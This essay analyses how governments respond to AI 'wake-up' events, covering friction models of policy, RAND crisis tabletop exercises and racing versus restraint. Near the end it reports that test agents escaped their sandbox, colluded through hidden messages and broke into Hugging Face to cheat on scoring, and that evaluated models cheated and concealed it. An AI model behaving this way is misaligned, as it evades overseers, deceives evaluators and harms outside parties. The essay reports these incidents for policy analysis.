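Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around them. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old, but they say their argument would hold even if research into AI methods became arbitrarily fast.

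In the subtitle of a May 2025 essay, included in their essay list *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, officials will mostly meet AI as a series of separate problems. Medical regulators will deal with diagnostic tools, and transport regulators with self-driving cars. A government waiting for AGI to arrive would then see no sudden change when it did.

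Narayanan and Kapoor are also suspicious of people who change their minds all at once. Interest in their essay on AI as normal technology rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they responded by asking how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product update was enough to change their views. The same objection applies to a president who comes to believe in superintelligence after one demonstration, because that president either knew very little beforehand or is inferring too much from a single event.

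Step-by-step adjustment also includes small wake-up moments. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new trading curbs that followed the 2010 Flash Crash as a regulatory success. Automated trading probably played a part in that sudden fall in share prices. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In both cases, as after Three Mile Island, regulators could respond to a single event with powers they already had.

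The argument is weakest on misuse, because criminals can use a new model as soon as it is released, without the reorganisation a company needs to profit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they argue that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. They propose resilience, meaning that society prepares to withstand attacks from any source. For example, schools, hospitals and power companies would get help finding their own software flaws, and firms that sell synthetic DNA would screen their orders better. They prefer this to restricting who can have powerful models, partly because they expect openly available models to catch up within months.

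The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but many people also like stories about sudden catastrophe, and neither preference is evidence of how fast AI will spread. A better objection is that officials can change their stance before AI has economic effects. The White House responded to Mythos Preview when about 50 organisations had access to the model. Slow diffusion is a reason to expect gradual social change, but it is only weak evidence about when a president will become frightened.

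In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why slow government can produce abrupt measures. Resilience requires laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies. In the United States, decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have made all three difficult, so action by the president alone starts to look like the only way to get anything done. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal government process. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, which came a few weeks after the essay, fit that description closely.

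These two sceptics expect AI to change society slowly, but they think a government that neglects ordinary policymaking may eventually take sudden, drastic action.

### Concern without a shock

The AI researcher David Krueger shares Soares's fear of AI but is much more hopeful about governments. Many people have told him that they hope for a warning shot, which he finds grim. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), he argues that one isn't necessary. He has watched concern about AI spread for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He argues that job losses could create the will to stop AI without any accident. In his view, most people already care about the danger but haven't been paying attention, so public statements and fairly harmless incidents can add to the pressure.

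Krueger's new argument is about politicians' self-interest. They could usually wait for a disaster before regulating food or factories, because the disaster was unlikely to kill them. A single AI catastrophe might kill everyone, including people in power. Once politicians see this, Krueger expects them to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival. His main precedent is the atomic bomb, whose importance governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

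The history supports about half of this. Roosevelt believed the warning in 1939 but took another two years to back a large programme. After the war, Washington and Moscow both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on the terms. Fear for their own lives may make leaders take a danger seriously without making them cooperate. Such fear also works only on leaders who already believe the danger is real, and the argument was meant to explain why they would believe it.

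A commenter on Krueger's post objected that most people form such beliefs emotionally and need something visceral to change them. The commenter added that it needn't be real, and that a film, a game or a detailed scenario might be enough, as *WarGames* was for Reagan. This partly supports the idea of wake-up moments, since a president's reaction to a film is still a reaction to a single event.

### Stillness and jumps

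Punctuated equilibrium, a well-tested theory in policy research, accounts for both long inaction and sudden change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set it out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). For long periods, a small group of officials, experts and companies controls a subject, and few others get involved. Complaints produce small corrections. Occasionally the group loses control of the subject. Newspapers describe it differently, other committees and courts take it up, and each new participant attracts more. Policy can then change more in two years than in the previous twenty.

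Their best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, overseen by a friendly congressional committee. By the early 1970s, courts and state governments were listening to critics, and press coverage had turned hostile. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. In 1978, utilities placed their last orders for new reactors for about three decades. The accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the event that stopped American nuclear power, happened after those orders, in March 1979.

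Researchers can test the theory on budgets without picking famous cases. In *Policy Punctuations* (1998), Jones, Baumgartner and James True calculated how much the sums Congress authorised for several dozen categories of federal spending changed each year from 1947 to 1995, after adjusting for inflation. If governments adjusted smoothly to many independent pressures, these changes should form roughly a bell curve.

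Most government budgets hardly change in a typical year, so the distribution of annual changes has a tall, narrow peak near zero. Compared with a bell curve, it has too few moderate changes and far too many enormous ones. Researchers have found the same shape in the budgets of several countries. In 2003 Bryan Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared different stages of American politics and found that the pattern was more extreme where action is harder. Election results and congressional hearings were closer to a bell curve, while budgets, which need many people to agree, were furthest from it.

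That last comparison suggests that the fat tails come from institutional friction, meaning the costs of deciding and agreeing that keep a government from acting until pressure passes a threshold. If violent shocks from outside were the whole explanation, the easy stages of politics should show fat tails as strongly as the hard ones. Annual budgets are limited evidence about AI, because they can't show whether officials moved in a week or in eleven months, and spending isn't the same as regulation.

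The simplest version of the friction model has two lines. P is the pressure on a government to act, C is the threshold, R is the strength of its response, and β is how strongly it responds to each unit of pressure above the threshold:

R = 0 when P is below C

R = β(P − C) when P is at or above C

Friction can turn ordinary pressure into extraordinary changes. Suppose that the yearly pressure to raise or cut a budget follows a bell curve, and that the government ignores pressure within one standard deviation of zero and responds only to the excess beyond that. The budget then stays the same in about 68% of years. Kurtosis, a measure of how far rare extreme values dominate a distribution, is 3 for a bell curve. For the resulting budget changes it is about 12, even though the pressure still follows a bell curve.

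### A prank call gets the credit

The more interesting case for AI is pressure that builds as each month's events add to the total. In the invented example below, C is 100 and β is 1.

| Month | What happens | Pressure added | Total P | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Call centres cut thousands of jobs | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| February | A company's safety memo leaks | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| March | An AI agent shuts down a major port | 35 | 60 | 0 |
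| April | Parents campaign against chatbots | 12 | 72 | 0 |
| May | A hospital's AI system loses patient records | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| June | More job losses | 11 | 97 | 0 |
| July | A prankster fakes a senator's voice | 5 | 102 | 2 |
| August | Nothing notable, but concern keeps growing | 10 | 112 | 12 |

The prank call was the smallest event of the year, though any newspaper would report that it woke the government up. Without the call, the total would have stayed at 97 in July and risen by 10 to 107 in August, so the government would have acted one month later. Without the attack on the port, and with pressure still growing by 10 a month after July, the government would have acted in November, four months later than it did. By this measure, the port attack mattered four times as much as the call.

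Everyone in this debate could find support in the table. Krueger would point to the total, which rises every month, and Narayanan and Kapoor to the half a year in which institutions carried on as usual. A scenario writer would begin the chapter in July. Soares could have correctly written in April that a major attack had produced no response, although the attack supplied about a third of the pressure that later moved the government.

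In the model, the July response is only 2, because pressure is barely above the threshold. The idea of a last straw therefore doesn't fully explain a very large measure straight after a trivial event. β might be high, for example because a nervous president overreacts. Or officials might deal with the whole backlog once they have made the effort to reach agreement, in which case the response would be βP, or 102. That is plausible for a legislature, where adding a clause to a bill that is already going to pass is much easier than passing a separate bill.

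An event can also lower the threshold without changing the pressure. If a powerful opponent of regulation resigned in June and C fell from 100 to 90, the government would act that month without a new incident. David Sacks's departure from the White House in March 2026 may have worked partly this way.

All of these results assume that people remember. If a fifth of the accumulated pressure faded each month instead, the same events would bring the total to a peak of about 57 in May, well short of 100. A steady 10 a month would hold it at around 50 indefinitely, and only a single event worth more than 50, which is bigger than anything in the table, could then move the government. So the dispute between Krueger and people who think a large shock is necessary depends heavily on how quickly concern fades. Small events are enough if concern lasts, but if the public gets used to each incident, as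 the hospital story suggests, a government may need one enormous event or a rapid series of smaller ones.

### Decisive event or last straw

In a second hypothetical country, total pressure is 20 at the end of June. In July an AI disaster adds 90, and the government acts. Without the disaster, pressure would have grown by 10 a month from August and would not have passed the threshold until the following April. Both countries acted in July, right after an event that everyone remembers, but the event brought the response forward by one month in the first country and by nine months in the second.

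The dates alone can't separate these cases. The model can't either if an analyst estimates P and C only after seeing what the government did, because some threshold will always fit. Analysts have to measure the pressure beforehand, using evidence such as the number of hearings and draft bills, polls, lobbying, and regular private surveys of officials. A steep rise in pressure over the preceding months would suggest that the event was a last straw. Knowing about earlier and larger incidents that seemed to have no effect would also help, because forgotten events may have created most of the pressure.

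A decisive event should change the stance of even those governments that were under little pressure before it. After Fukushima, most countries with nuclear power kept their plants. Germany decided to close its reactors, but it already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, so the accident there looks more like the final addition to pressure that had already built up.

A measure's content and drafting history also help show how much an event influenced it. Drafts of President Biden's cybersecurity order, for example, predated the Colonial Pipeline shutdown that seemed to prompt it. The event probably mattered more if the measure closely matches it than if the measure addresses old complaints. The evidence for Mythos Preview's influence is fairly strong, because the White House had so recently favoured leaving companies alone and its order then dealt with hacking. Mythos therefore looks decisive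 for the order's subject, but less clearly so for its signing on 2 June, which followed weeks of lobbying and bad polls.

The wider alarm of September 2026 will be much harder to assign to one event. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names two triggers, the Hugging Face break-in and the public resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bryant (2026), in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*, adds warnings that month from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Sinha also counts a wave of alarm about AI roughly once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause. If some concern remained after each wave, the 2023 letter, which many people consider a failure, deserves part of the credit for whatever governments do next.

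Outsiders can learn little from a government's inaction, as Britain shows. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that pressure for a law on frontier AI grew there in the early autumn, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already made training a frontier model illegal. The lack of a bill that month doesn't show whether the government was at 30 or at 97.

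People who have given up on policy are therefore drawing a strong conclusion from weak evidence. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes members of the AI safety community who had lost hope of a political solution by November 2026, and calls this premature. That month, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors inside AI companies. If a law of that kind follows an accident in 2027, people will probably credit the accident, even though the proposals came before it.

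## What alarmed officials choose: racing or restraint

Pressure on a government, however it builds up, doesn't determine how the government will respond. An official who learns that a new model can break into almost any bank could conclude that the country should build such models faster, so that it has the best ones. But the official could also decide that the country should defend against them, for example by helping banks fix their software, or restrict who may train, sell or use them.

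A government can strengthen its defences while either building AI faster or limiting it, but building faster and limiting often conflict. A government can limit its own developers or a rival's, for example with export controls on chips. These two kinds of limit are easy to confuse, but holding back a rival is closer to racing than to restraint.

### An attack that nobody can explain

The research organisation RAND has explored these choices through role-play. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Over two hours, the players get two briefings on a crisis, discuss courses of action prepared by their fictional staff, and make a recommendation to the president. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs in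 about a year, across nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential*, RAND's series on the exercises, describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a scenario called Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were the only players in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first turn, players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it, and other countries report similar attacks.

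All four groups argued about the culprit, because the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had escaped human control, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks, and that help would be hard to get while mobilising against China.

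Players found some measures that made sense whoever was guilty. These were mostly defensive, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive action.

In the second turn, a week later in the story, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want. All four groups now wanted to attack the agents, with ideas ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. All four also wanted to cooperate with China and wished that a back channel already existed. (Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents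 in September 2026.)

The players did not turn against AI development, even though a rogue AI was to blame. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five plans that players wanted, none of which would restrict the training of new models. One plan would keep AI research going during the attack, because some players in every run thought defenders would need AI too. The players were dealing with an emergency and may have left longer-term rules for later. But a wake-up moment is often an emergency, and if Leicht is right about the influence of the first shock, measures adopted in a hurry could be hard to replace.

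### A rival's moonshot

Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times, involves no attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that US intelligence first tells players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

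Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules for AI companies, and they saw a case for giving the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about the larger aim, though they had all heard the same briefing. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

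A simple comparison shows how this can happen. Slowing down is worthwhile if

Δa × D > Δr × L

Here Δa is how much slowing down reduces the chance of a disaster with one's own AI, and D is the harm such a disaster would do. Δr is how much slowing down raises the chance that a rival gets the technology first, and L is the harm from that. An event that convinces officials that AI is twice as powerful as they thought may double both D and L, which would double both sides of the comparison and leave the choice unchanged.

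As an invented example, suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of losing the race by 30. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if a disaster would be more than six times as bad as losing. If the rival also slowed down, and each side could check on the other, the added chance of losing might fall to 3 points. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if a disaster were more than 0.6 times as bad as losing. Evidence that a rival will accept a deal can therefore change the decision more than another frightening demonstration.

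Much of the argument in Two Moonshots was about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected one favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures.

Officials put defence first when the attackers were criminals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials' priorities included reviewing how exposed their infrastructure was, testing models independently, and agreeing on thresholds for declaring a crisis. Acting against the developer was awkward because the state had funded it and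 would have had to admit a mistake. In the second turn, an open-weight model with the same abilities appeared, so the government lost most of its influence through FlowGPT's developer.

Players also put defence first in RAND's pandemic scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the specific groups seeking biological weapons, but their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

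### What two hours of role-play can show

Girven describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly describes their strengths. People who try to respond to a crisis soon discover that two options conflict or that they lack crucial information. The finding about blame in Robot Insurgency is one such discovery, and it would be useful even if no real official ever behaved like the players.

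The exercises are much weaker evidence of how often officials would choose each course. If half of all such groups would make a given recommendation, all four groups in a sample would still make it about 6% of the time. The runs also shared a scenario and prepared options, which may have steered every group in the same direction.

Role-play also leaves out the hardest parts of a real decision. Players learn in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, while a real president might hear one agency say so and another deny it. The players don't risk money or office. They advise a president who isn't in the room, and in May 2026 one phone call to the real president undid weeks of agreement among his officials.

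*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to examine how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. Players who feared that their own nuclear systems were vulnerable didn't rush to strike first. Confidence in their own cyber weapons was more dangerous, because it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. If AI has similar effects, a demonstration that makes officials feel strong could be riskier than one that makes them feel exposed.

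Some players may later face the real decision. In May 2026, senior national security officials from six federal agencies attended a retreat with RAND that included an exercise called "cyber surprise", according to Sunnylands (2026), the estate that hosted the retreat. Such exercises could help researchers study how officials act in a crisis, and could also influence how they act.

### Protecting a nation or protecting everyone

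Securitisation is political scientists' term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in the 1990s. Someone with authority declares that something valuable is in mortal danger and offers a way out. If the people whose consent matters accept this, measures that would normally be unthinkable become acceptable. The number of deaths doesn't decide whether this happens. A power station whose smoke kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country will lead to complaints, while a missile that kills five may lead to war.

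Whether officials alarmed by AI choose racing or restraint depends largely on what they say is in danger. If they say it is the nation, the threat is a rival with better AI, and the obvious measures are secrecy, spending and speed. Restraint shared with the rival starts to make sense when officials describe AI itself as a threat to humanity. Research on how great powers have handled threats to everyone, including nuclear and biological weapons, suggests that they tend to fail when they treat them mainly as threats to the nation. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which groups have influence at home, and what leaders believe.

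The atomic bomb is the main example. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and both countries went on to build thousands. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses this history to examine how a dangerous technology gets adopted and then becomes hard to give up.

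Biological weapons are the more hopeful case, since governments agreed in 1972 to ban them completely. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. So even a leader who sincerely describes a danger as common to all humanity can have good reason to distrust the other side.

Critics have used this theory against Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AGI project. By one count, his essays mention national security 31 times and humanity six times, and they usually present China as the existential threat. The critics consider his forecast partly self-fulfilling, because officials who accept his description of a race will start to race. They also doubt that the United States could build up a lead and then use it for safety work, as he recommends. Officials who believe the country's survival depends on its lead may refuse to give up any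 of it. The Manhattan Project continued even though the Allies had good evidence by the end of 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

Aschenbrenner has good replies to some of this. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, 20 months before his essays appeared, so he was describing a rivalry that officials already believed in. He also takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously. He argues that only a country far ahead of its rival could stop for some months to fix a problem without falling behind, and he wants the United States to use its lead to offer China a deal. If China would race regardless, American restraint would mainly make China more likely to win.

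Much of his case depends on that "if", and he barely examines it. He dismisses a pause in a few words. But his own forecast of enormous costs implies that few countries could build AGI, which should make an agreement easier to monitor. The critics are also optimistic in assuming that governments that come to fear AI itself would trust each other enough to stop.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many writers connect the two and call the match China's "Sputnik moment". According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it.

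People disagree about how much the 2016 Go match influenced China's 2017 AI plan. When the plan came out, Quartz noted that two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government had told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats played a role. Harvard's Belfer Center traces the plan's targets to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the Sputnik comparison, but his account features a later match, in May 2017, against the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, accepts the 2016 match as one turning point but calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan.

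| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | "Internet Plus" programme includes AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | China lists 15 scientific megaprojects, without AI |
| October to December 2016 | The White House publishes three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | The science minister announces a coming national AI plan |
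| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the plan |

The Ke Jie match can't have prompted the decision to write a plan, because the minister had promised a plan two months before the match, according to the Wilson Center (2017). The Lee Sedol match is a more plausible cause, but AI was already part of a national programme eight months before it, according to the list of policies in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Four agencies also released a three-year plan two months after the Lee Sedol match, which is very little time to write one from nothing.

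The American reports may have mattered as much as the match. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Ding says that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" rose sharply after both, and that some policymakers concluded from the reports that the United States was far ahead in planning. AI was missing from the list of megaprojects four months after the match but was added after the reports, which fits this explanation, though the July list may have been settled before AlphaGo played. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, adds that people in China expected the reports to lead to a major American strategy, which had not quite materialised by 2019. China may therefore have sped up partly to match an American effort that barely existed.

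The plan's contents also suggest older motives. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, describe it as a product of central planning rather than a moonshot. The plan covered everything from healthcare costs in an ageing country to city traffic, and it gave a declining science ministry a way to stay relevant. As with the NSA's interest in Reagan's computer security directive, a surprising event helped an agency that already knew what it wanted.

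China chose to build faster. Its plan called for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, about ten times its 2017 size by Ding's calculation. The science ministry led a new office to carry out the plan, with 15 other agencies taking part. The government also named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek as a "national team", although New America points out that the projects it assigned them had already begun. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls for "vigorously developing AI" while attaching great importance to its risks, but it sets numerical targets for output and none for safety.

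### DeepSeek and a "wake-up call"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests and was far cheaper to use. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump said that evening that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to compete to win. He also suggested that cheaper AI could be good news.

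Despite the phrase, this was hardly a wake-up moment, because Trump's stance didn't change and R1 gave him a reason to continue. On 21 January he had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American datacentres. Two days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Both came after R1's release but before the market fell, and both had taken more than a week to prepare.

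The measures that followed targeted China, and none restrained American developers. Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, mainly because they feared that user data would reach the Chinese government. In April the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. Officials were already considering this before R1, which strengthened the case for it. By July the administration had agreed to let the sales resume. The same month it published an AI action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

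OpenAI's o1 model had shown similar reasoning ability in September 2024, and Washington had reacted much less. The comparison isn't perfect, because R1 was also cheaper and openly available. Those differences could have led officials to worry that anyone could run such a model, but most of them talked about China.

### What tips the choice

The cases compare as follows, with Mythos Preview included because it set off the best-documented real response.

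| Event | Who seemed responsible | Rival ahead? | Defence at hand? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, if China is blamed | A rival state | Unclear | Partly | Confrontation |
| Robot Insurgency, rogue AI | AI agents | No | Very little | Defence, cooperation with China |
| Two Moonshots | A rival's programme | Possibly | No | Split between racing and a deal |
| FlowGPT | Criminals | No | Yes | Defence |
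| AlphaGo | An American-owned company | Yes | No | Racing |
| DeepSeek R1 | A Chinese company | Nearly level | Only for user data | Racing, limits on the rival |
| Mythos Preview | Possible future attackers | No | Yes | Defence, some limits on access |

The table has only seven rows, and four describe games. But blame seems to matter most, since it changed the response in Robot Insurgency while the damage stayed the same. Events that officials read as a rival's advance led mainly to racing. Advocates who ask whether a warning shot would cause a backlash against AI should therefore also ask whose AI the backlash would target.

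A country that is behind doesn't always race. In 2017, China had about half the AI capability of the United States on Ding's rough index, a gap that money and time might close. In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary offers a pause when his country is losing. Whether a country races or seeks limits may therefore depend on whether it thinks it can catch up. An agreement would require both sides to doubt that they can win, or to fear the consequences of winning.

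When a model can also be used for defense, alarmed officials can respond in a way that few people oppose. Banks could use Mythos to find their own flaws, so the White House could act without choosing between the companies and their critics. This may prevent a rash decision, but it also lets officials postpone deciding on limits. Defensive use would help much less if the danger were a model that deceives its developers, because banks have no repair for that comparable to a software patch.

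Officials also have some freedom to decide what an event is about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no foreign government was involved. CSIS's *Red Kraken* pairs the break-in with a speech Xi gave a day after OpenAI disclosed it, and treats them together as signs of a new age of cyber strategy. CSIS then ran an exercise with members of two House committees on improving American cyber defences. One of those committees exists to deal with competition from China.

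## Whether the alarm lasts: July to December 2026

For alarm to have a lasting effect, a government has to stay alarmed long enough to adopt a measure, and the measure has to survive after officials move on. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs 1972) is the best-known account of how alarm rises and fades. Downs, an economist, thought the American public's interest in a problem followed an "issue-attention cycle" that had little to do with how bad the problem was.

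### Downs's five stages

In the first stage, a few experts worry about a bad condition that the public hardly notices. Dramatic events then cause public alarm and a euphoric belief that society can fix the problem fairly soon. In the third stage, people realise what fixing it would require, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit someone, often millions of people, as smog comes from cars that drivers want to keep. Interest then declines because some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By this time, another issue is usually causing alarm. In the final stage, the old issue gets only occasional bursts of attention.

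Issues in the final stage still get more attention on average than issues the public never discovered. One reason is that governments create institutions during the alarm, and these "almost always persist". Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty. Congress replaced the office with another agency less than three years after the article appeared and abolished that agency in 1981, but some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start preschools, are still running.

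*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim about what remains after alarm fades. But that figure is less reliable than it looks, because the paper's table puts the peak for education, one of the five, in the last period studied, so there was no later activity to measure. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s and isn't among the five, was about as active after its peak as before.

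Peters and Hogwood also point out that Downs doesn't say whether people recognise the costs before or after the government acts. If an agency already exists by then, its staff and clients will defend it, but if people recognise the costs first, there may be no agency to defend. The June 2026 order on testing AI models nearly failed this way when David Sacks raised its possible costs with the president on the morning of the planned signing.

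According to Downs, issues that go through the cycle tend to have three features: most people don't suffer from the problem, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem isn't exciting to watch, or no longer is. AI fits the first two well but the third badly, because companies kept disclosing strange new incidents throughout the second half of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

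The most important of these incidents happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Without being told to, the AI agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

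The direct harm was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the AI systems had defied their developer, the danger officials had mostly ignored after Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Gwern had objected that one observer's warning shot is another's minor bug. That objection is weaker when the developer, which has good reason to prefer "minor bug", chooses the more alarming description. But OpenAI had some interest in adding "the world", since this presented the failure as an industry-wide problem.

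Even inside OpenAI, the warning was slow to reach people with authority. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Two days to a bill

Members of Congress responded almost at once. By 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model did something risky that its developer had not intended. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models.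 Senator Mark Warner cited the incident to support his proposal for testing by the NSA, which he had made before OpenAI's disclosure.

The kill-switch bill closely matched the event, much as the June order on hacking tests had matched Mythos. It also shows that some officials can wake up to the danger of losing control of AI before anyone gets hurt. But a bill needs only a sponsor, so it is weak evidence about Congress as a whole. At this point the White House said only that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation.

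The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a similar incident that week. A model it was investigating had tried to hack the institute's testing systems but did no damage, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. The institute also found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat during evaluations and rarely admitted it afterwards.

At the end of July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent a letter questioning how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its test environments. In another letter, the attorneys general of 15 states went further, telling OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding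 Transparency From OpenAI*. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* dates what appears to be the same letter to 3 August. All 15 attorneys general were Republicans, including those of Texas and Florida, so concern about runaway AI extended beyond the president's opponents.

Federal officials sounded much calmer. At a security conference in Las Vegas that week, Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said the government "won't just sit by and let you make a Terminator factory", but declined to say how it would stop one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He also said that the administration was still focused on innovation, and that letting companies move fast and break things had "actually worked, mostly". In his view, frequent conversations with AI executives would prevent more crises than regulation would.

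The White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss its framework for testing new models. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) connects the meeting to the recent incidents, but the June order's deadline had just passed, so the meeting would probably have happened anyway. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, so it is hard to tell whether the break-in changed the framework.

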